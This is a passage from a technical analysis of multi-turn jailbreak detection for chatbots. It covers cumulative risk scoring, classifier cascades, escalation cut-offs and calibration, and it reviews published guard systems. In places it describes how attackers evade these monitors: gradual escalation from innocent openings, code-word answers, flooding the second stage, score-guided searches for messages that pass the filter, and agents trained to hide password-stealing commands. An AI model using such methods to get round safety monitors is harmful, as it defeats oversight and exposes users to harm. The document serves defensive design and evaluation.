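| 2 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
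| 5 | 0.30 | 1.4 | **4.7** | 0.15 | 0.6 |

No turn in the attack scores above 0.30, so a cut-off of 0.5 on single turns would miss the attack. The total reaches the alarm threshold at turn 5.

The baseline κ fully corrects for a scorer that sets the odds too low by the same factor for every message, provided that the operator measures κ with the same scorer. For example, if the scorer halves the odds for every message, all the log-odds fall by the same amount, and so does κ, so the totals don't change. If it scores only attacks too low, each attack turn adds less to the total, and an attack turn that scores at the baseline adds nothing.

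### CUSUM with a five-level score

A score from 1 to 5 has no log-odds, so an operator can use the logarithm of each level's likelihood ratio instead. With the ratios in the invented example for the cost rule, a score of 1 subtracts 1.8 from the total, and scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 add 0.2, 1.1, 1.3 and 2.7. On average, a harmless turn lowers the total by about 0.8, unless the total is already at zero, and an attack turn raises it by about 0.8.

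CUSUM is fairly tolerant of missed signals at the very start of an attack, but much less tolerant once evidence has begun to build up. With an alarm height of 4, an attack whose turns all score 3 triggers an alarm at turn 4. If the scorer wrongly gives the first turn a 1, the total stays at zero and the alarm comes one turn later. If it wrongly gives the third turn a 1, that low score cancels most of the evidence from the first two turns, and the alarm doesn't come until turn 7.

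The same addition can cause false alarms for harmless users who keep asking about a sensitive subject. A nurse whose questions about drug doses all score 3 would also trigger an alarm at turn 4. Adding the logarithms treats each score as independent evidence, but all four scores may come from the same misunderstanding. This is more serious than the ordinary compounding of false alarms over a conversation, because no single turn needs to reach the cut-off.

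### What the optimality result assumes

Yan and colleagues cite a 1986 proof that CUSUM is optimal, meaning that no other rule with the same rate of false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay between the start of a change and the alarm. The proof assumes that the scores are independent and that the designer knows their distributions before and after the change. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) point out in *Breaking the Assumptions* that the amounts CUSUM adds must also average below zero in harmless conversations and above zero once an attack begins.

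SafeDream's baseline, as Yan and colleagues define it, doesn't quite meet this last condition, because subtracting the average for harmless conversations makes the average harmless step zero, not negative. Since the total can't go below zero, random falls only partly cancel random rises, and the total tends to grow as a harmless conversation continues. This hardly matters over five turns, the average length in their main test set, but it could cause many false alarms over fifty. A slightly higher baseline would fix the problem, but the weakest signals would no longer raise the total.

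### SafeDream's results

SafeDream computes its risk scores from the internal activations of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, after that model has read the conversation so far. If the CUSUM total is high but still below the alarm threshold, SafeDream uses a small predictive model to simulate the next three turns, eight times with typical attack messages and eight times with harmless ones. A large gap between the two sets of simulated totals also triggers an alarm.

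Yan and colleagues tested the system on three collections of attacks. They compared these with harmless conversations that GPT-4o had written on the same topics, so that the system couldn't identify an attack by its topic alone.

| Test set | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 88.7% | 7.9% |
| SafeDialBench | 91.8% | 6.6% |
| SafeMTData | 89.7% | 8.0% |

On average, SafeDream's alarm came a little over one turn before the first harmful reply. This timing was its main advantage, as its detection rates stood out less. On XGuard-Train, a rival method that retrains the model to refuse attacks had a recall of 87.9 per cent with 7.0 per cent false alarms.

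The researchers also ran the system without CUSUM:

| XGuard-Train | Recall | False-alarm rate | Turns of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 |
| Without CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 |

In this system, CUSUM reduced false alarms by requiring more evidence before raising an alert, so it caught fewer attacks and caught them later. It did not detect attacks that the individual scores had missed. A stricter cut-off without CUSUM might have had a similar effect, so a fairer comparison would set both versions to the same false-alarm rate.

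These results also can't show how well CUSUM would work with a scorer like THRD's. SafeDream's scores already reflect the history before it adds them up. SafeDream also needs access to a model's internal activations, and all the tests used one model.

### Requiring several flags in a row

A simpler rule raises an alarm only after several consecutive turns reach the cut-off. Factories and radar operators have long used rules of this kind to ignore isolated random signals. The invented scorer for the cost rule shows the possible benefit. If the scores are independent, these are the chances that a given turn, or a given run of turns, meets each condition:

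| Condition | Harmless | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| One score of 5 | 1% | 15% |
| One score of 3 or more | 15% | 60% |
| Two in a row of 3 or more | 2.3% | 36% |
| Three in a row of 3 or more | 0.3% | 21.6% |

Three moderate scores in a row are better evidence of an attack than a single 5, because they are rarer in harmless conversations and more common in attacks. But a rule that requires three in a row can't raise an alarm before the third turn, and one missed signal resets its count to zero, whereas CUSUM usually keeps some of the earlier evidence. If false alarms cluster, runs of moderate scores would also be more common among harmless users than the table suggests.

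In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested a rule of this kind on a different problem. Their system monitors a stream of attack prompts to detect when attackers switch to a method that is new to it. It averages the evidence over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm if the average stays above a threshold for three steps in a row. Requiring a longer run increased the share of new methods detected but delayed the alarm. Detection probably improved because a longer run filters out more chance alarms, so the threshold can be lower.

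The three-step rule detected the new method in 45.8 per cent of streams. A rule that added up evidence over the whole history detected it in 64.8 per cent, but only 37.7 per cent when the researchers limited it to the last ten prompts. This is good evidence that using a long history helps detection when each signal is weak. However, the streams contained 1,000 prompts, and most conversations would end before ten turns.

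One advantage of a short memory is that old evidence eventually stops counting. In Qian and colleagues' system, anything more than 12 prompts old has no effect on a new decision. In a chat, this would keep an early misunderstanding from raising suspicion an hour later.

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied monitors that check a reply while the model is still writing it. They found that requiring consecutive flags increased the share of the relevant text that a monitor flagged, but did not make the first alarm come earlier.

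### HRGuard's threshold sweep

Other systems let old evidence fade gradually. Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *HRGuard*, describe a system that stops AI assistants from helping users to manipulate people in close relationships. A language model labels each turn, and the labels determine a turn score r. Signs of financial grooming add 5, for example, and a safe refusal subtracts 4. The running total is

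cₜ = max(0, 0.85 × cₜ₋₁ + rₜ).

The system intervenes if a turn scores at least 5 or the total reaches 6, and certain serious labels trigger an intervention directly. Four turns that each score 2 give totals of 2, 3.7, 5.1 and 6.4, so the system would stop the conversation at the fourth turn, even though no turn scores close to 5.

Tan and colleagues varied the turn threshold from 4 to 6, the threshold for the total from 5 to 7, and the decay factor from 0.70 to 1.00. When the system was given each user's role (attacker or potential victim), none of these changes affected the intervention rate, which stayed at 49.5 per cent of conversations with Llama-3.2-3B and 46.3 per cent with DeepSeek-v4-pro. Using either threshold alone gave the same rates as using both.

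The attacks were too obvious to test the thresholds, so this is not evidence that the system is robust. The median attacker turn scored about 13 to 15, more than twice the highest turn threshold. If all five turns of a conversation have the same score, the total makes a difference only when that score is between about 1.6 and 5. A useful test of accumulation would need many attacks with turns in that range.

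The thresholds mattered slightly more for potential victims. Without information about the user's role, the system wrongly blocked 5.2 to 8.4 per cent of people asking for help, depending on the model and settings. The lowest thresholds produced the most false alarms.

### When there is nothing to add up

All these methods work only if attack turns score at least slightly differently from harmless ones. If the sequences of scores from attacks and from harmless conversations have the same distribution, any rule that uses only the scores will flag both equally often, so its recall will equal its false-alarm rate at every cut-off. An August 2026 audit by Pratap and colleagues found a result close to this for a CUSUM monitor, which had a recall of 12.11 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 15.1 per cent.

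Neither Corll's formula nor the weighted average caught any of the attacks in two other collections, one of which contained gradually escalating conversations. The messages in both collections used innocuous language without any of the listed phrases, so there were no scores to add. Corll left both collections out of the main results because phrase matching can't detect such attacks. One of them was SafeMTData, on which SafeDream had a recall of 89.7 per cent. SafeDream also adds up scores differently, but the more important difference is that its scorer assesses the conversation's meaning.

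Yan and colleagues also compared several ways of telling attacks from harmless conversations on the same topic. A classifier that processed each turn separately had an AUROC of 0.517, where 0.5 is chance, while one that processed the turns as a sequence reached 0.908. The exact value of 0.517 is doubtful because it fell to 0.410 when the researchers shuffled the turns, which shouldn't affect a classifier that ignores their order. But the large gap suggests that single turns sometimes contain almost no usable evidence.

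In such cases, the system needs to score more text at once. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* scores overlapping groups of consecutive user messages and takes the highest result. Two messages together can score higher than either one alone, so the limit on averages doesn't apply. Larger groups provide more context, but they mix more harmless text into each score, which can hide an attack. Scoring the whole history at once has the same drawback.

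Some guard models still handle whole conversations well. Mishra and colleagues gave three language models complete transcripts of synthetic attacks and harmless conversations, and all of them separated the two almost perfectly. A weighted average of three warning signs, including drift from the original topic, had an AUROC of only about 0.60. On attacks written by people, the guard model Qwen3Guard still reached 0.997, but Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695. The human attacks and the harmless conversations came from different collections, so a model could have scored well partly by recognising the source.

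Mishra and colleagues also trained a small model to combine the warning signs over time. It reached 0.919 on the human attacks, although its training data included none. It also raised false alarms on 11.6 to 20.0 per cent of ordinary chats, while the weighted average, with a cut-off taken from another data set, flagged all of them.

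## Using the scorer to decide what gets a second check

A score too weak to justify a refusal can still justify a closer look. In a cascade, a cheap classifier rates every turn, and a slower, more accurate one examines only the turns that the first has flagged. Engineers call this handover "escalation". A false alarm from the first classifier then leads to a second check instead of a refusal, which changes where the first cut-off should be.

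### Why the first cut-off can be much lower

Suppose the second check catches a share r₂ of the attack turns it receives and wrongly refuses a share f₂ of the harmless ones. Let c be the cost of one check, including the delay to the user. As before, C_F is the cost of a wrongful refusal, C_M is the cost of a missed attack, and K = C_M / C_F.

If the first stage flags a harmless turn, the expected cost is now c + f₂ × C_F, not C_F. If it flags an attack, the expected saving is r₂ × C_M − c. The first stage therefore has its own cost ratio:

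K₁ = (r₂ × C_M − c) / (c + f₂ × C_F).

In the invented example used to explain the cost rule, a K of 10 made only a score of 5 worth a refusal. Suppose the same operator adds a second check that catches 95 per cent of attacks, wrongly refuses 1 per cent of harmless turns, and costs a hundredth as much as a wrongful refusal. K₁ is then about 475. The likelihood ratio that a score needs falls from 9.9 to 0.21, so every score except 1 is worth a second check. Of 10,000 turns, 100 of which belong to attacks, the two policies give these results:

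| | Refuse at a score of 5 | Second check from a score of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack turns stopped | 15 | 85.5 |
| Harmless turns refused | 99 | 40 |
| Turns that get a second check | 0 | 4,050 |
| Total cost | 949 | 225 |

The first stage now flags 40 per cent of harmless turns instead of 1 per cent, but the system refuses fewer of them. This advantage depends on the penalty for each check being low. If c were a fifth of the penalty for a refusal, K₁ would fall to about 44 and the best cut-off would be 3.

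### When both stages must agree, and when either may flag

Let r₁ and f₁ be the recall and the false-alarm rate of the first stage. In a cascade, the system refuses a turn only if both stages flag it. If their errors are independent, the rates multiply:

- recall = r₁ × r₂
- false-alarm rate = f₁ × f₂

An operator could instead refuse a turn if either stage flags it. An attack then gets through only if both stages miss it, and a harmless turn only if both stages pass it:

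- recall = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)
- false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

In this example, the first stage has 90 per cent recall and a 10 per cent false alarm rate, and the second has 95 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false alarm rate. The last column is based on the assumption that one turn in 1,000 belongs to an attack.

| Rule | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 90% | 10% | 0.9% |
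| Second stage alone | 95% | 1% | 8.7% |
| Both must flag | 85.5% | 0.1% | 46.1% |
| Either may flag | 99.5% | 10.9% | 0.9% |

Per million turns, the cascade misses 95 more attack turns than running the second stage on everything, but it avoids about 9,000 false alarms and runs the second stage only about 101,000 times. Even ignoring the saved computation, the cascade is better than the second stage alone if a miss is less than about 95 times as bad as a false alarm. The lower false-alarm rate matters even more over a whole conversation, because false alarms add up from turn to turn.

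The "either" rule loses most of the computing savings, because the second stage has to examine the 90 per cent of turns that the first did not flag. It suits cases where a miss would be catastrophic, or where a flag leads to something much milder than a refusal.

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, apply the same arithmetic to judging whether a test jailbreak succeeded. They assume that 5 per cent of jailbreaks succeed, that a simple first scorer has 90 per cent recall and a 30 per cent false alarm rate, and that a second judge has 85 per cent recall and a 10 per cent false alarm rate. Of 1,000 attempts, the first scorer reports 330 successes, only 45 of them real. The judge removes about 256 of the 285 false reports, which raises precision from 14 to 57 per cent. It also rejects about seven real successes, so recall falls from 90 to 76.5 per cent. These figures are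 calculated from assumed rates, not measured.

### Errors that both stages share

Independence between the two stages' errors is a strong assumption. A small language model might give a question about killing a frozen process a high risk score because of the word "killing", and a larger model trained on similar data might make the same error. The harmless turns that reach the second stage are those the first stage wrongly flagged, so they may be harder than average for any classifier.

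Suppose the second stage repeats the first stage's verdict in a share ρ of cases and judges independently in the rest. With the rates from the example, the cascade performs as follows:

| Share of copied verdicts (ρ) | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.5% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 86.0% | 1.09% |
| 50% | 87.8% | 5.05% |
| 100% | 90.0% | 10.00% |

If the second stage copies a tenth of the first stage's verdicts, false alarms become eleven times as common, while recall hardly changes. Under the "either" rule, copying lowers recall instead. If the second stage copies half of the verdicts, the share of missed attacks rises from 0.5 to 5.25 per cent. In both cases, using similar models removes most of the benefit for which an operator would choose the rule.

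Noumi and colleagues conclude that two prompts to the same model are "one detector with extra latency". They recommend that the second stage use a model from a different provider, a different kind of evidence, or a fixed rule about something the first model can't fake. THRD may also amount to one detector if a single model runs all of its checks.

Some published systems combine classifiers that make different errors. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares a simple classifier based on word frequencies with Mamba-130M, a small neural network. On familiar kinds of jailbreak, their errors overlapped by 23 per cent. That is low enough to make a second opinion useful, but much higher than it would be if the errors were independent. Mamba's F1 score of 0.960 implies that it was wrong on about 4 or 5 per cent of all prompts, so if the errors were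 independent, it would also have been wrong on only about that share of the prompts the simple classifier got wrong.

Cunningham and colleagues found a similar benefit from using different kinds of evidence. On jailbreak attempts, scores from a probe, which reads the protected model's internal activations, agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the probe with the larger classifier stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers, and used less compute. The researchers chose the weights on the same data they used for testing, which inflates the results for every pair, but equal weights did nearly as well for the best pair.

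### A miss at the filter is final

Lowering the first cut-off reduces misses only if attacks score at least slightly higher than the lowest-scoring harmless turns. An attack that the first stage scores as clearly harmless still gets no later check.

Majhi and colleagues built GuardChain, a three-stage filter that starts with fixed text patterns, continues with the word-frequency classifier, and sends only uncertain prompts to Mamba. They tested it on collections of attacks that were absent from its training data. The word-frequency classifier confidently labelled 72 per cent of these attacks harmless because it had not been trained on their vocabulary, so they never reached Mamba. Sending 20 per cent of the unfamiliar prompts to Mamba raised the F1 score from 0.435 to 0.573. Because the test set consisted almost entirely of attacks, that score means the system still missed about three-fifths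 of them.

A classifier that uses more compute is also not always more accurate. When the researchers disguised attacks with misspellings, swapped characters and invisible symbols, their best low-compute classifier scored more than 26 F1 points higher than a language model with two billion parameters.

Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, studied the same problem in attacks on websites. Their fast model either closes a web request as harmless or passes it on, and they set its cut-off so that it passes on no more than 5 per cent of harmless requests. They trained several fast models with one family of attacks left out, then measured how much of that family the models passed on. For path traversal, in which an attacker tries to reach files that a website does not mean to expose, the results were:

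| Fast model | Passed on when trained on this attack | Passed on when the attack was new |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, a small language model | 99.8% | 55.4% |
| Laya, after fine-tuning | 99.3% | 31.1% |
| Model based on short character sequences | 97.3% | 2.1% |

With ModernBERT as the first stage, even a perfect second stage would have caught only 55.4 per cent of the new attacks. The figure varied from 50 to 81 per cent over ten training runs, although every run handled the known attacks well, so testing on known attacks did not reveal the problem.

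Jev and Clef, two commercial models that can answer such questions without special training, sent at least 97.6 per cent of the attacks in every family for a second check. Their developers haven't disclosed their training data, which may include these public attacks. But Jev also sent on all nine exploits in a small set that became public after its release.

The study used single web requests, so its percentages don't apply to chat. But multi-turn attacks present the same difficulty, because their early messages are meant to look unlike known attacks.

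### What a cap on escalation does

*Escalate or Close* applies a fixed false-alarm cap of 5 per cent to escalation instead of refusal. This limits the second stage's workload, but not the number of missed attacks. With a stricter cap of 0.1 per cent, Jev escalated 82 to 97 per cent of each attack family and Clef escalated 68 to 91 per cent, while one version of ModernBERT escalated only 6 per cent of the new path-traversal attacks.

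If the second check takes few resources to run, a cap can also leave it underused. On the invented five-level scorer, a 5 per cent cap gives a cut-off of 4, which passes on only 30 per cent of attack turns. The calculation above gave a cut-off of 2, which passes on 90 per cent. The cap is the better way to choose a cut-off only if the second check can't handle more turns, for example because people do it.

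The cap isn't guaranteed to hold either, because an operator sets it using past harmless traffic, and future traffic may differ, sometimes because someone has deliberately changed it. Kisielewicz and colleagues padded harmless requests with meaningless text and found that Clef passed on 97 per cent of them. An attacker could use such requests to overwhelm the second stage. Blocking them all would be hard, because real customers also send unusual-looking requests.

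The operator therefore needs a rule for turns that the second stage can't get to or can't judge. Letting them through would reward attackers who flood the second stage, while refusing them would cause mass refusals whenever it is overloaded. Answering them under constraints is a possible compromise. Noumi and colleagues recommend at least recording such cases separately, because counting them as harmless makes a system look safer than it is.

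Attackers can also search for a message that the first stage will let through. Kisielewicz and colleagues ran an automated search guided by Jev's scores and got 43 per cent of the attacks in a sample past Jev within 300 queries. However, Jev's answers varied, and when the researchers resubmitted the successful requests, it sent them to the second stage 60 per cent of the time. Clef answered consistently, so the 26 per cent of attacks that got past it within 150 queries kept getting past it. An operator can make this kind of search harder by hiding scores from users.

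An operator could estimate how many attack turns the first stage misses by sending a random sample of unflagged turns to the second stage. In the example with one attack turn in 1,000, the first stage misses about 100 attack turns in every million turns. A 1 per cent sample of the unflagged turns would contain about one of these and add about 9 per cent to the second stage's work. On a small service, a useful estimate would take a long time.

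### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's system is the most fully documented cascade for a major commercial chatbot. Originally, one classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the reply alone. Attackers could get around this by spreading a harmful question over several parts of a long prompt, or by having the model answer in code words that made sense only alongside the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the reply together with the prompt while the model is still writing. This improved protection, but the safeguards needed 50 per cent more compute.

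They then added a first stage about a third the size of the main classifier. They set its cut-off low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier internal tests, so it flagged up to 10 per cent of traffic. Computation fell by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier. Only part of this came from the cascade, because a newer, more efficient main classifier alone reduced computation by a factor of three.

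The first stage accounted for about 77 per cent of the remaining compute, since it ran on every exchange. Passing on fewer exchanges would have saved little, so a larger saving required a first stage that used less compute. The final system therefore starts with a probe, which adds almost no compute because the protected model produces the activations anyway. The probe sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier.

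| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 test queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The table shows a smaller improvement than the paper's introduction, which compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent that Anthropic published for its 2025 system. The researchers' own version of the earlier design refused 0.073 per cent of production traffic, and the final system refuses slightly more than the cascade without a probe. The strongest argument for the probe is that the final system uses about an eighth of that cascade's computation. The researchers measured the 0.05 per cent in a trial alongside the live service,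 using a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025 to January 2026.

Anthropic paid outside testers to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that would get detailed answers to all eight questions in a set about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A weakness counted as serious if it produced answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Against the earlier design, testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries, and four of them worked on all eight questions. Against the final system, they found one serious weakness in about 198,000 queries and roughly 1,700 hours of work, and it was not universal.

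The final system may be no safer than the cascade before it, which was cheaper to build. Testers found five serious weaknesses in that cascade in 569,000 queries. At that rate, 198,000 queries would reveal 1.7 on average, and one or none about half the time. Even at the earlier design's rate, they would reveal one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The questions and the testers' payments also differed between rounds, and the systems protected different Claude models.

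Participants in the test programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but expert testers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The probe also raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. All the tests concerned weapons of mass destruction, where harmful replies have recognisable content, so they provide little evidence about subjects where harmful and ordinary requests look more alike.

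OpenAI uses a different kind of first stage. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier decides only whether content relates to biology, and a check that uses more compute runs only if it does. A topic filter has an advantage against gradual attacks, because the innocent opening messages are usually on the same topic as the harmful request. It also sends every biologist's ordinary questions to the second stage, so the number of false alarms these users get depends on the quality of that stage. An attacker who replaces all the technical terms with neutral words might still avoid the filter.

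### Two cut-offs

The cascades described so far let the first stage clear a turn but not refuse one. Kramár and colleagues tested a version for Gemini in which the probe can do both. It has two cut-offs, τ₁ and τ₂:

- if the probe's score is at most τ₁, the system treats the prompt as harmless
- if the score is between τ₁ and τ₂, a language model decides
- if the score is at least τ₂, the system treats the prompt as an attack

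The language model was again Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the probe passed about 8 per cent of prompts to Flash, the two together had a lower weighted error than either alone. The weights were the same ones used to set the probe's cut-off. The margins of error were wide, so the improvement over Flash alone is uncertain. The saving is much clearer, since one version of the cascade did better than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. That would mean passing on about 2 per cent of prompts if those prompts were of average length.

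A probe that needs little compute can improve on a much more capable model because the two make different errors and the probe is most reliable at the ends of its range. Prompts with extreme probe scores don't go to Flash, so it can't make mistakes on them.

With two cut-offs, some false alarms also become final. In the invented example, the system could refuse turns that score 5 immediately and send those that score 2 to 4 to the second check. Recall would rise slightly, from 85.5 to 86.3 per cent, but the share of harmless turns refused would rise from 0.4 to about 1.4 per cent. The upper cut-off would also save few checks, because only about 1 per cent of turns score 5. It is worth having only if harmless users almost never get the top scores.

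Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes Google DeepMind now uses in Gemini, but they also say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The cascade's average error rates therefore apply only to a fixed set of prompts, and a determined attacker would get past it more often.

### Whether to send the middle scores on

An operator using an ordinal score has to decide which levels get a second check. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) compares two options in a system that monitors AI agents. The agents carry out tasks on a computer by issuing commands, and the researchers trained some of them to add a hidden command that steals the user's passwords. A small classifier rates each command as safe, warning or critical in about 4 milliseconds. The second check is a language model that reads the conversation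 and judges whether the user's request justifies the command.

| Policy | Hidden commands caught | False-alarm rate | Sent to the judge | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 0% | 4 ms |
| Judge sees critical commands | 100% | 1.73% | 42.9% | 520 ms |
| Judge sees warnings too | 100% | 4.45% | 63.2% | 764 ms |

The judge removed about 90% of the classifier's false alarms. Also sending it the commands that had warnings made the system slower and more than doubled the false-alarm rate. Those commands go through if the judge doesn't check them, so each harmless one it wrongly flags is a new false alarm.

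The test could not have shown any benefit from checking the warnings, because its malicious commands were all identical and the classifier rated every one as critical, leaving no attacks among the warnings. The early turns of a gradual attack, however, are likely to score below critical. Nearly half of the first turns in the attacks on THRD scored between 2 and 3, and a system that sent only 4s and 5s for a second check would skip them. An operator should look at where attacks fall on the scale before copying the policy that worked best here.

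The choice of judge also mattered. The results in the table are for a model with two billion parameters. A version with 0.8 billion had a lower false-alarm rate, 0.73 per cent, but it cleared two malicious commands that the classifier had flagged. GPT-5-nano, a commercial model, caught every malicious command with a false-alarm rate of 0.67 per cent, but added an average delay of about two seconds. A weak second stage can clear attacks that the first correctly flagged, which is why recall in a cascade is a product of two rates. When Pallakonda and colleagues could not read a judge's verdict, they counted the command as blocked, so unreadable verdicts added false alarms but no misses.

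### Responses between an answer and a refusal

A flag can lead to responses other than a second check or a refusal. THRD answers turns with medium scores under constraints, Anthropic's apps send some flagged prompts to a less capable model, and other systems show a warning. The cost rule can also indicate when one of these responses is worth using.

Suppose a milder response costs a harmless user a share g of what a refusal costs, and prevents a share s of the harm that a refusal would prevent. Let o be the odds that the turn belongs to an attack, or p / (1 − p) for a probability of p. Then:

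- the milder response is better than a normal answer if o > g / (s × K)
- a refusal is better than the milder response if o > (1 − g) / ((1 − s) × K)

There is a range of odds between these limits only if g is smaller than s. A milder response therefore has to prevent a larger share of the harm than the share of the inconvenience it causes. A warning inconveniences users very little, but it may not stop a determined attacker. A fallback model can do well on both counts if it is good enough for ordinary questions and too weak to help with a serious attack. But the fallback may be nearly as bad as a refusal for a specialist who needs the stronger model.

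In the invented example with K = 100, the best single cut-off was 2, at which the system refused 40 per cent of harmless turns. If a constrained answer has a g of 0.2 and an s of 0.6, the system should give constrained answers to turns that score 2 and refuse those that score 3 or more. It would then refuse 15 per cent of harmless turns and give constrained answers to another 25 per cent, and the total cost per 10,000 turns would fall from 4,960 to 4,180.

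*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes a range of responses for government chatbots, where a wrongful refusal could keep someone from getting benefits or legal information. Three of the design's seven layers can't block a message alone and only add to a running risk score. When the system refuses, it offers another route, such as a conversation with a member of staff.

Patil modelled the false-alarm figures rather than measuring them in use. Estimates from earlier research imply that the system would refuse 7.8 per cent of harmless queries if every layer could block messages independently. Under the proposed design, the figure falls to 2.6 per cent, mainly because Patil assumes that only 30 per cent of flags from the three layers would lead to a block. If 10 per cent did, the figure would be 1.2 per cent, and if 50 per cent did, it would be 4.0 per cent. The estimate therefore shows how much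 such a rule could help, but its actual benefit is still unknown.

Patil also simulated four of the layers on 1,436 test cases. The raw false alarm rate was 13.8 per cent, and it fell to 2.9 per cent when the system blocked a message only if there was further evidence, such as a high running score or suspicious content in at least two turns. Patil's comparison with other defences lists this lower rate next to a detection rate of 72.9 per cent. But the detection rate includes every flag, even those that would not lead to a block, so the two rates are based on different rules.

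According to Patil, the stricter rule still caught all the gradually escalating attacks in the simulation. The rule produced no false alarms on 550 harmless single prompts, probably because one message rarely provides the further evidence the rule requires. For the same reason, it may let through many harmful requests that arrive in one message.

Patil estimates that a human review of a difficult case would take 2 to 15 minutes, and aims to send fewer than 5 per cent of legitimate queries to staff. On a service with a million queries, 5 per cent would be 50,000 reviews, which would take more than 4,000 hours at five minutes each. If a review were weighted as heavily as a wrongful refusal, K₁ in the earlier example would fall from 475 to about 8, and the cut-off for sending a turn to a person would have to be at least as strict as the cut-off for refusing it.

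## Measuring whether the scores are calibrated

The calculations so far assume that the operator knows how often attacks and harmless turns get each score. In practice the operator has to measure these rates, and a scorer can do well on one measure and badly on another.

| Question | Usual measure |
|---|---|
| Do attacks score higher than harmless turns? | AUROC |
| What share of the turns at each level are attacks, and is that share stable? | Reliability table, expected calibration error |
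| Would people give the same scores? | Quadratic weighted kappa, mean absolute error |
| Does the cut-off flag the intended share of harmless turns? | False-alarm rate on real traffic |

### How the measures work

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. With five levels, many attacks and harmless turns get the same score, and each tied pair counts as half a correct ranking. The invented scorer used to explain the cost rule has an AUROC of 0.812. Renumbering its levels as 10, 20, 70, 71 and 500 would not change this value.

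A reliability table lists the share of turns at each level that are attacks, as the last column of the invented scorer's table does. In that table, only 13.2 per cent of turns scored 5 were attacks. This is not a fault as long as the operator knows the figure and it stays the same from month to month.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces such a table to one number. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), it is the most common calibration measure in deep learning. It sorts cases into bins by their stated probability, finds the gap in each bin between that probability and the actual frequency, and averages the gaps:

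ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |actual frequency − stated probability|,

where n_b is the number of cases in a bin and N is the total. A score from 1 to 5 states no probability, so it has no ECE until someone assigns a probability to each level. If an operator read the five levels as 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent, the invented scorer would have an ECE of 14.8 percentage points. If the operator used the shares in the reliability table, the ECE would be zero.

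Studies of guard models usually calculate ECE by comparing the model's confidence in its verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", with how often that verdict is right. If a guard's confidence is 95 per cent but its verdicts are right only 80 per cent of the time, the gap is 15 points.

A low ECE doesn't make a scorer useful. If 1 per cent of turns are attacks, a scorer that gives every turn a 1 per cent chance of being an attack has an ECE of zero, but an AUROC of 0.5. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, also improves when a scorer separates attacks from other turns, but only slightly when attacks are rare. The invented scorer, with the right probability for each level, has a Brier score of 0.0096, compared with 0.0099 for the scorer that gives every turn the same probability.

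For agreement with human ratings, the mean absolute error is the average distance in levels. Quadratic weighted kappa squares each distance, so large disagreements count for more, and allows for agreement by chance:

κ = 1 − D / D_chance.

D is the average squared difference between the scorer's ratings and the human ones, and D_chance is the same average if the two sets of ratings were paired at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Both measures are worth reporting because most turns should be rated 1. If human ratings had the same distribution as the invented scorer's, a scorer that gave every turn a 1 would be off by only 0.62 levels on average, but its kappa would be 0.

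A scorer that agrees well with human raters applies the rubric as they do, but its scores may still not predict attacks, since an attacker's opening message may look innocent to those raters too.

The false-alarm rate is the easiest of these to check on live traffic. When attacks are rare, the operator hardly needs labels, because the share of all turns flagged is close to the share of harmless turns flagged. At a cut-off of 3, the invented scorer flags 15 per cent of harmless turns and 15.45 per cent of all turns. The sample must be large, because ten flags in 1,000 harmless turns are consistent with a true rate from about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. Recall is much harder to measure, because the operator needs to know which turns were attacks.

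### A shift of one level

Suppose an operator replaces the model behind the invented scorer, and every score rises by one level, except 5s, which stay the same. The table below assumes that human raters agreed exactly with the original scores and that the operator still uses the original probability for each level.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.812 | 0.810 |
| ECE | 0 | 1.5 points |
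| Mean absolute error | 0 | 0.99 levels |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 1 | 0.61 |
| Harmless turns flagged at a cut-off of 3 | 15% | 40% |
| Attack turns flagged at a cut-off of 3 | 60% | 90% |

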